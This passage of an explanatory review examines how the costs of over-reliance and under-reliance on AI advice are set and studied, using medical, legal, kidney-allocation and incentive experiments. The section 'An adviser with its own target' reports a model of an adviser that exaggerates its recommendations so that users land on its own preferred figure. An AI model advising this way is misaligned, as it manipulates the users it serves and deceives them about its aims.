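People may not answer such questions consistently. Menghani and colleagues suggest asking several questions with randomly chosen numbers and fitting one ratio to all the answers. They would also warn anyone whose answer favored a system that was worse in both respects. But one ratio can't represent the views of a person who tolerates small inequalities and finds large ones unacceptable. The paper offers the question only as an example and doesn't report any policy-maker's answers. It also puts the question to the policy-maker rather than to the defendants,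 who suffer from the false alarms.

### Inferring weights from past decisions

Researchers can infer the weights from professionals' decisions instead of asking hypothetical questions. For example, a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% appears to consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm.

*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much doctors' decisions can vary. The study covers checkups in China at which doctors judged whether couples planning to conceive were at high risk of an abnormal birth. Doctors ranged from flagging hardly anyone to flagging almost everyone. Among those with at least 300 diagnoses, the false-alarm rate averaged 23.6%, with a standard deviation of 23.0 points.

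These doctors may have differed in skill, and not necessarily in how bad they considered each error. Suppose a doctor considers a missed problem four times as bad as a false alarm, and therefore flags couples whose risk seems to be at least 20%. If the doctor's estimates are all twice the true risk, the doctor will flag couples whose true risk is only 10%. A researcher who assumes the estimates are correct will infer that the doctor considers a missed problem nine times as bad as a false alarm.

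Even a correctly inferred ratio might not be worth copying. Feng and colleagues cite research suggesting that financial gain, pressure from patients and fear of lawsuits can influence doctors. An AI that learned its weights from such doctors would learn to protect them from lawsuits as well as protect their patients.

To compare the doctors with an algorithm, Feng and colleagues assume that each doctor applies one fixed cutoff to every patient. This assumption rules out doctors who are more cautious when a missed problem would harm the patient more, although those doctors may make better decisions than the others.

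They also found a way to improve decisions without knowing anyone's ratio. If an algorithm detects more of the real problems than a doctor does without raising more false alarms, it is better whatever the ratio, as long as the same ratio applies to every patient. After allowing for chance, their algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. Replacing those doctors' diagnoses with the algorithm's raised the overall detection rate by 46.6% and lowered the false-alarm rate by 10.1%. Someone still had to choose how far to reduce each kind of error.

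### Courts, insurers and regulators

Legal claims can put a dollar value on errors. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) reports that malpractice payments for failing to diagnose breast cancer average close to $1 million per litigated case, while a false positive costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. By these figures, a missed cancer is about 830 times as bad as a false positive. A radiologist using this ratio would follow a "Normal" label only if it were at least 99.88% reliable. In a group where one woman in 200 has cancer, they would call back every woman whose risk, given her image, was still at least about a quarter of the average.

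This ratio is misleading because the $1 million applies only to missed cancers that lead to litigation. If only one missed cancer in fifty led to such a payment, the average payment per missed cancer would be $20,000 and the ratio would fall to about 17, but the harm to each patient would be the same. The $1,200 covers follow-up care but not the patient's weeks of worry. Different parties can also pay the two amounts, with the AI's developer paying the claim and the patient or a health insurer paying for the follow-up.

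Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki use such costs to design insurance for AI developers. They minimize the average of the worst losses, called conditional value-at-risk, rather than the average of all losses. In their mammography case study, choosing a threshold for accuracy made conditional value-at-risk 77% higher than necessary in screening and 297% higher in diagnosis. Under their proposed contract, the insurer would require the developer to use the threshold that minimizes this measure, so the insurer would in effect choose the weights. That may prevent ruinous claims, but it won't necessarily minimize the average harm to patients.

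Liability may have more influence on the weights as the law changes. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki cite, extends no-fault liability to software and AI systems. Courts mostly hear about harm that someone noticed and could blame on someone else, so weights based on court awards are likely to have the same flaw as weights based on viewers' complaints.

Regulators can also act before any harm occurs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The article doesn't mention under-reliance or set a ratio between the two errors. A hospital that complied would still have to decide how many needless scans to accept to prevent one missed cancer.

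### Net benefit

Medical researchers often compare diagnostic tests by their net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It subtracts false alarms from correctly detected cases at an exchange rate set by the patient's threshold:

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)] / number of patients,

where t is the lowest risk of disease at which the patient would want to be treated. For the man who would agree to a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, the exchange rate is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter. Four unnecessary biopsies cancel out one detected cancer.

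Suppose 1,000 men take two tests for prostate cancer, each with a yes-or-no result. Test A finds 80 cancers and leads to 200 unnecessary biopsies, while Test B finds 90 and leads to 260. For the man with a 20% threshold, Test A has a net benefit of (80 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.030 and Test B has (90 − 65) / 1,000 = 0.025, so he should prefer Test A. For a man who would agree to a biopsy at a 10% risk, nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one detected cancer. Test A then has a net benefit of about 0.058 and Test B about 0.061, so he should prefer Test B.

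Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, so each reader can find the result for their own threshold. A hospital that calculated net benefit only at 10% would choose Test B for everyone, including the first man. The method shows how the exchange rate affects the choice of test, but it can't determine whose threshold the hospital should use.

### Publishing results for many cost ratios

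An October 2026 study of kidney transplants shows how developers can report results without choosing one ratio. In the United States, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors are never transplanted. Organizations offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and a kidney that many patients refuse may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Staff can offer a kidney out of sequence to place it faster, but this bypasses patients with higher priority.

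In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the probability p that a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 places on the list. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence, and β to needlessly taking an easily placed kidney out of it. A kidney should then stay in sequence if p is at least 1 / (1 + β), the same formula as the reliance threshold.

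The researchers evaluated their models at seven values of β from 0.1 to 9. At 0.1, a kidney leaves the normal sequence unless its chance of early acceptance is at least 91%. At 9, it leaves only if that chance is below 10%. The paper plots how many hard-to-place kidneys each model would identify at each value, and how many other kidneys it would needlessly take out of sequence. A reader who gives more weight to the order of the list than the researchers do can use a different point on the curve.

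The detailed results use a β of 0.5, which makes missing a hard-to-place kidney twice as bad as needlessly diverting a kidney past patients. With that weighting, the most accurate model identified 3,300 of the 4,944 better-quality kidneys that were hard to place, and needlessly diverted 1,870 of the 13,612 that were not. A simpler benchmark based on a standard score of kidney quality found 485 fewer of the hard-to-place kidneys and needlessly diverted 1,111 more of the others, so at these settings the model was better however the two errors are weighted.

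The ratio also affects how often people have to review a case. The researchers combined two simpler models that recommend an action only if it is best across the range of uncertainty in their predictions. At a β of 0.5, the pair settled 93.5% of cases and deferred the rest. They settled the smallest share when β was near 1.

Publishing results for many ratios is useful only if readers understand what the ratio compares. In this study, a kidney counts as hard to place if nobody in the first 100 places accepts it, but only about 58% of kidneys still unplaced at that point were eventually discarded. Someone who thinks losing a kidney is twice as bad as a needless bypass should therefore use a β of about 0.86 instead of 0.5, which lowers the threshold from 67% to 54%. If offering those kidneys out of sequence would save only some of them, β should be even higher.

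Pollack and colleagues chose 0.5 themselves and leave how to elicit a ratio to future work, suggesting that studies of clinicians and organ-procurement staff could help. Asking patients wouldn't settle the ratio, because those at the top of the list have reason to want a higher β than those further down. Earlier research cited in the paper found socioeconomic differences among recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys, so it also matters which patients the system bypasses.

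### An adviser with its own target

An adviser that can predict how a user will respond to advice may be able to replace the user's weights with its own, even if the user makes the final decision. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that wants the user's decision to land on a particular target, which might be the truth or whatever suits the adviser's institution. The user takes a weighted average of their own initial estimate and the advice, and doesn't suspect the adviser of having a target.

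Suppose a client thinks $50,000 is the right amount to invest in a fund, and the adviser wants them to invest $70,000. If the client weights the advice and their own view equally, the adviser can get that result by recommending $90,000. The client then settles on $70,000 and may feel they have resisted the sales pitch.

A second opinion doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the client always consults a personal AI too, the AI recommends $50,000, and the client gives all three figures equal weight. An adviser that can predict this recommends $110,000, and the average is again $70,000. The adviser misses its target only if it doesn't know whether the client will ask the AI or can't predict what the AI will recommend. If there is a 50% chance that the client will ask, for example, the best recommendation is about $96,000, which leads the client to invest about $73,000 without the AI and $65,000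 with it.

The model assumes the adviser knows how much weight the client gives each source. It also assumes the adviser can recommend any figure, but a probability cannot exceed 100%. A client who discovered the adviser's target would probably stop taking the advice at face value.

Liu and Sinchaisri tested part of the model with 69 people, who forecast figures such as the number of applications to a city grant program. When participants saw recommendations from an official AI and a personal AI, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own initial forecast, 0.37 to the official AI and 0.28 to the personal AI in their final forecasts. In some rounds, the official AI's recommendation was adjusted to offset the personal AI's error, so that the average of the two was exactly right. The average error of the final forecasts was 24.9 in these rounds, compared with 30.3 when the official AI's advice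 was unadjusted, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The official AI's target was the true value, so the experiment didn't test an adviser whose interests conflicted with the user's.

It did show how easily people can be put off seeking a second opinion. When participants had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's advice, they obtained it in 50.7% of rounds. With ten-character codes, they did so in 24.6%, partly because many ran out of time. The tasks changed along with the codes, so the codes may not explain the whole drop. Still, a company that controls how much effort it takes to check its advice has some influence over whose weights prevail.

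### Overruling the user's weights

The main argument for letting users set the weights is that they know their own aims. A patient who cares for a disabled child may have good reason to dread a week in hospital more than most people do, and a designer who has never met the patient can't account for that.

Users may misjudge rare harms, which is an argument against letting them set the weights. Someone who takes a 1% risk of serious harm fifty times has about a 60% chance of coming through unharmed, and could reasonably conclude from that experience that caution is a waste of effort. If they then say that a missed cancer is only four times as bad as a needless scan, they may be expressing a considered preference, or they may never have thought about what a late diagnosis involves.

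A designer can't tell from the number alone whether the patient understands the harm, but can describe it and ask again. If the patient learns what treatment for an advanced cancer is like and still answers four, overruling them would replace their values with somebody else's. An AI that answers millions of people doesn't have time for this conversation before every piece of advice. It will need default weights, and it can state them and let users change them.

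The case for overruling users is stronger when other people bear some of the harm. If the X-ray checks for tuberculosis instead of cancer, a patient with a missed infection may pass it on. The patient's own ratio may leave out the people they would infect, so a public health authority has good reason to set a minimum weight on missed cases. More cautious patients could still choose a higher weight.

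The authority might set this minimum too high, since the public will blame it for outbreaks but not for needless scans. So it should impose the minimum through an open rule about who must have a scan, and leave the AI's stated probabilities accurate. People who think the rule is too strict can then see the ratio behind it and argue for a different one. They couldn't if the authority had instead told the developer to make the AI sound less sure of its "Normal" labels.

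## How stakes vary across tasks, and whether users respond to them

Even a user who sets their own weights needs different ones for different tasks. The same person might ask an AI to translate a menu, a letter from their landlord and the label on a medicine bottle. The harms from over-reliance and under-reliance can differ between these tasks, both in size and in their ratio to each other.

The reliance threshold depends only on the ratio between the losses from over-reliance and under-reliance. The size of those losses determines how much a wrong decision matters and how much effort is justified to avoid one. Suppose some advice is right 90% of the time and either error causes a loss of 1. The threshold is 0.5, so the user should follow the advice, with an expected loss of 0.1. Finding out for certain whether the advice is right would therefore be worth up to 0.1. If either error causes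 a loss of 100 instead, the threshold is still 0.5 and the user should still follow the advice if they can't check it, but a check is now worth up to 10.

Suppose only one error gets worse, so that following wrong advice loses 100 while rejecting right advice still loses 1. The user should then follow advice only if it is at least about 99% likely to be right. Rejecting advice that is 90% likely to be right loses 0.9 on average, so checking it first can save at most 0.9. Raising the loss from following wrong advice to 1,000 wouldn't make the check more valuable, because the user already avoids that error by rejecting the advice.

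### When it is rational to accept a worse answer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, include effort in a model of AI advice. A person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one loses β, and working out an answer takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, accepting is at least as good as solving when

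P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β ≥ P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ.

The left side equals P_AI × (γ + β) − β, and the right side equals P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ. The two βs cancel, which leaves

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

The total stakes here are γ + β, the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. A rational person will therefore accept answers from an AI somewhat less accurate than they are, even if they know exactly how accurate each is. The larger the stakes, the smaller the gap in accuracy they will tolerate.

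Suppose a person is right 85% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and working out an answer takes effort worth 1 penny. If a right answer earns 6 pence and a wrong one earns nothing, the person should accept answers from any AI that is right at least 68% of the time. Accepting this AI's answer earns 4.8 pence on average, while solving the problem earns 5.1 pence minus the penny of effort. If a right answer earns 60 pence, the cutoff rises to 83%, so the person should solve the problem themselves. The two options are equally good when a right answer earns 20 pence, because the person's five extra percentage points of accuracy are then worth exactly a penny.

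Holstein and colleagues call it over-reliance when someone accepts answers from an AI less accurate than they are. But if effort is taken into account, someone earning 6 pence who does this has made the best choice available and has no decision regret. This becomes a problem when somebody else pays for the errors. A reviewer who earns 6 pence per document has the same reason to accept the AI's answer whether a mistake would cost the client £6 or £6,000. Raising the stakes of a task reduces this kind of over-reliance only if the person doing it has more to gain or lose.

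### Paying people to answer for themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose paying people a bonus for correct answers they work out themselves. In their model, a bonus of λ / P_H exactly removes the incentive to accept a less accurate AI's answers. In the example above, that is about 1.2 pence.

A larger bonus for working out the answer oneself causes under-reliance. Suppose a right answer earns 3 pence, plus another 3 if the person worked it out. Someone who is right 85% of the time earns 0.85 × 6 − 1 = 4.1 pence by solving, but only 3 pence by accepting an answer from an AI that is never wrong.

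The researchers tested these rates, among others, on 180 people who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves on another screen. The AI was better than people on ten of the images, worse on ten, and about equal on the rest. Each payment scheme had the same maximum of £1.80:

- The baseline group earned 6 pence for every right answer.
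- The static group earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image themselves.
- The dynamic group earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for solving an image themselves, but only if the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
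| Accuracy where the AI does better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The drop in reliance is probably smaller than the first row shows. These averages give extra weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted the AI's answer, and the static group's rate was above 13.0% for each of the three kinds of image.

People can also use an AI's answer without officially accepting it. The static group chose to solve an image but submitted the AI's answer in 45.4% of cases, compared with 17.3% for the baseline group. Some of these people must have agreed with the AI after looking at the image, but others said they did it for the bonus. Copying may also explain why both bonus groups accepted fewer answers on the images where the AI was better, yet were more accurate on them.

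The dynamic bonus helped most where people were better than the AI, as the researchers intended. Its overall effect was only one percentage point, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. That effect is highly significant in the paper's weighted test, but it wouldn't be close to significant in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people. The dynamic group also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 for the baseline group and 17.0 for the static group. An employer with a long queue of cases might prefer the static bonus, which produced the most right answers despite having the lowest accuracy.

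This experiment varied the reward for working independently, and the bonus groups earned less than the baseline group for accepting a correct answer, so it didn't test whether over-reliance shrinks as stakes rise.

### An experiment in which higher stakes backfired

In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), over-reliance increased when the stakes were higher. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then again with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild, and stood to lose some of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening, and stood to lose some of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The analysis covered 24 people in the low-stakes group and 28 in the high-stakes group.

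When they had the AI's advice, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group (d = 0.44) but were no more accurate. They also gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI more often, a small to medium effect (r = 0.27). Johnson counts every such match as over-reliance, even when the participant had already made the same mistake alone. When the participant started out right and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept their own answer 33% of the time with raised stakes and 42% with low stakes, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

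In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds of keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, but cut the odds of switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one by about 40%. So slower decisions went with sticking to one's own answer, whether or not it was right. With raised stakes, extra time had almost no estimated effect on whether people kept a right answer. The estimates therefore support a weaker claim than Johnson's conclusion that, with raised stakes, people deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer.

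The raised-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake, since both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5. The bonus, the accuracy target and the description of the disease all changed together, so any of them could have caused the difference. For example, a 90% target might have made people doubt that they could succeed alone. The bonus depended on accuracy over the whole task, so participants couldn't tell how much a mistake on any one image would cost them. It also treated missed cases and false alarms alike, although the description of the disease gave people reason to think one was worse than the other.

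### Other experiments on stakes

Several other experiments found that people accepted wrong advice less often when they had more to gain from being right. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 114 people to find the exits of large mazes with an AI's help. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the reward was 50 cents. Highlighting the AI's proposed path had a larger effect, because people could follow the path and see whether it went through a wall. In the effort model, the reward raises γ and the highlighting lowers λ.

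In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 450 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, and a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some of the problems wrongly. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot, this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without payments or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart. But the feedback alone could have taught them that the chatbot made mistakes, and they still accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

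Only one of these experiments attached an explicit penalty to each wrong answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose six questions about small details in films because the AI nearly always got them wrong, then put them to participants. In the groups with stakes, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. Answering therefore raised a participant's expected earnings only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right.

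The stakes helped a little. In the version that reminded people of the payments before every question, those with access to the AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions with stakes and 5.3 without. Their share of right answers was 16% with stakes and 11% without. But even with stakes, they declined to answer only 8% of the questions, got about 76% wrong, and lost about 6 cents per question. People with the same stakes but no AI declined 41% of the questions and lost only about half a cent per question.

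In another version, people with both stakes and AI advice rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Someone who believes they have a 73.5% chance of being right should answer. Their mistake was trusting the advice, so raising the stakes could help only by making them question it.

Higher stakes can also increase under-reliance. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, had 143 students choose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and a human expert with a 60% chance, with €4 paid for success on any task. The algorithm was chosen by 50.7% of students when the task was driving, reading medical scans or assessing criminal cases, compared with 70.8% when it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. Choosing the expert lowered expected earnings by 40 cents on every task,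 and the students knew the exact chances of success, so misjudging the odds can't easily explain the difference. However, the stakes varied only in the task descriptions, since the students' own payoffs were the same throughout.

In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used an automated car in a driving simulator. They trusted it less, monitored it more and took over more often on a high-risk drive than on a low-risk one. This was sensible, but the higher stakes may not have been the reason. It rained heavily on the high-risk drive and the car sometimes swerved slightly, so drivers had reason to think it was less reliable. The high-risk drive also always came after the low-risk one.

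The results may conflict because stakes mainly affect effort, and effort helps only if it can reveal the right answer. Trying harder can help people solve a maze or notice the trick in a reasoning problem, but staring longer at an ambiguous image may not help them tell whether they or the AI is right. This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them was designed to test it. Vasconcelos et al. varied both the reward and the ease of checking, but analyzed the two effects separately. Most of these experiments also put no more than a few dollars at stake, so they provide little evidence about how a doctor behaves when a patient could die.

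### Advice for an unknown purpose

A general-purpose assistant often has no information about what a user will do with its answer. If it recommends an action anyway, it has to rely on an assumption about the stakes, and a bad assumption can make the recommendation harmful even when the facts behind it are accurate.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes et al., 2026) gives the example of a college deciding whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support has a loss of 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out has a loss of 1,000. The college should therefore offer support if the risk of dropping out is at least 9.1%.

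Suppose half the students have a 5% risk of dropping out and half have a 30% risk. Without an AI, the college can't tell them apart and supports everyone, with an expected loss of 82.5 per student. An AI that uses both the risks and the costs recommends support only for the high-risk half, which reduces the loss to 60. If the AI uses the risks but treats the two errors as equally bad, it recommends supporting nobody, and the loss rises to 175, more than twice the loss without an AI.

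The AI's estimate doesn't need to be exact. Its advice would be right if it estimated that a missed dropout was anywhere from about 2.3 to 19 times as bad as unnecessary support. An assistant that can roughly identify the kind of decision the user faces may therefore do well enough, provided it detects when it can't.

Small models often fail to identify when information about costs is missing. Yamin and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on decisions with cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:10. In half the cases, they replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training on such cases, they did so in 85% to 99.7%. The paper cites earlier evaluations in which leading models made fairly coherent decisions, so larger assistants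 may need less help.

Yamin and colleagues trained the models to make no decision when a cost was missing, but an assistant can often do better. If a student has an 80% risk of dropping out and only the cost of unnecessary support is unknown, support is worthwhile unless that cost is above 4,000. The assistant could tell the college this and let it judge whether the cost is that high.

Sometimes the possible uses differ too much for one guess to suit them all. Suppose someone sends an assistant a photo of a mushroom and asks whether it is a chanterelle, which is edible. The assistant is 95% sure that it is, and answers with this confidence are right 95% of the time. If the user wants to label the photo, a wrong label and a missing label each carry a loss of 1, so the threshold for relying on the answer is 50%. If the user plans to eat the mushroom, poisoning carries a loss of 10,000 and throwing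 away a good mushroom a loss of 10, so the threshold is 99.9%.

The table shows the average loss per user if everyone does what the assistant recommends. The averages are based on the assumptions that clues in the conversation would reveal 90% of the people who plan to eat the mushroom but wrongly flag 5% of the others, and that answering a question adds 0.1 to a user's loss.

| What the assistant does | 1 user in 100 plans to eat it | 1 user in 1,000 plans to eat it |
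|---|---|---|
| Says yes to everyone | 5.05 | 0.55 |
| Tells everyone not to rely on the identification | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Infers the purpose from the conversation | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Asks what the answer is for | 0.24 | 0.16 |

An assistant that averages over the likely uses picks whichever of the first two policies has the lower loss. It warns everyone if more than about one user in 550 plans to eat the mushroom, and otherwise says yes to everyone. An assistant that guards against the worst case always gives the warning, even if almost nobody would eat the mushroom. Each approach gives all users the same answer, even though their needs are very different.

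When one user in 100 plans to eat the mushroom, asking users their purpose is much better than either alternative. When only one in 1,000 does, inferring the purpose is about as good and spares users the question. The assistant could also combine asking and inferring, by asking only when the conversation leaves the purpose in doubt and a dangerous use is possible.

The assistant could instead report the 95% and leave the decision to the user. If everyone applied the right threshold, this would have the same benefit as asking a question, without making the user answer one. But if one in five of those planning to eat the mushroom thought 95% was safe enough, the average loss in the first column would be 1.13, slightly higher than if the assistant warned everyone. The assistant could reduce this risk by adding that 95% is enough for a label but far too low for eating the mushroom.

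### Rare catastrophic errors

If one user in 100 plans to eat the mushroom and the assistant says yes to everyone, that 1% bears 99% of the total loss. The average loss therefore depends almost entirely on how many such users there are, how often the identification is wrong and how bad poisoning is, all of which are hard to estimate.

A developer could easily miss the dangerous cases. If one user in 1,000 plans to eat the mushroom, a sample of 500 conversations has about a 61% chance of including no such user. In a sample without one, saying yes to everyone would look like the better policy, however large a loss the developer assigned to poisoning.

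Very high reliability is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an AI is right at least 99.9% of the time, a tester would need about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. An AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases has an 82% chance of making no errors in a 200-case test. Under Rothblum and Yona's rule for miscalibrated predictions, a person should never eat the mushroom on the AI's advice if the AI's stated reliability could be off by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

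The weights may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. If poisoning has a weight of 1,000, the threshold for eating the mushroom is 99.0%, and if it has a weight of 100,000, the threshold is 99.99%. A user whose AI is right 99.5% of the time should follow its advice in the first case and reject it in the second. But with the original AI, which is right 95% of the time, the user should throw the mushroom away in both cases. Users often don't need precise weights when one error is catastrophic and they lose little by avoiding it.

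The weights matter much more when both errors are very bad. Suppose an AI warns of a gas leak in an intensive care unit, and such warnings are right 10% of the time. Moving the patients needlessly has a loss of 1,000, and ignoring a real leak has a loss of 10,000. The expected loss is 900 for moving them and 1,000 for staying, so moving them is better. If the loss from ignoring a real leak is only 5,000, the expected loss of staying falls to 500 and staying is better, and nobody is likely to know these losses to within a factor of two.

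In this case, a reliable check would be worth up to 900. With one, the hospital would also not need to settle the weights, because people who know whether there is a leak will make the same decision at either cost.
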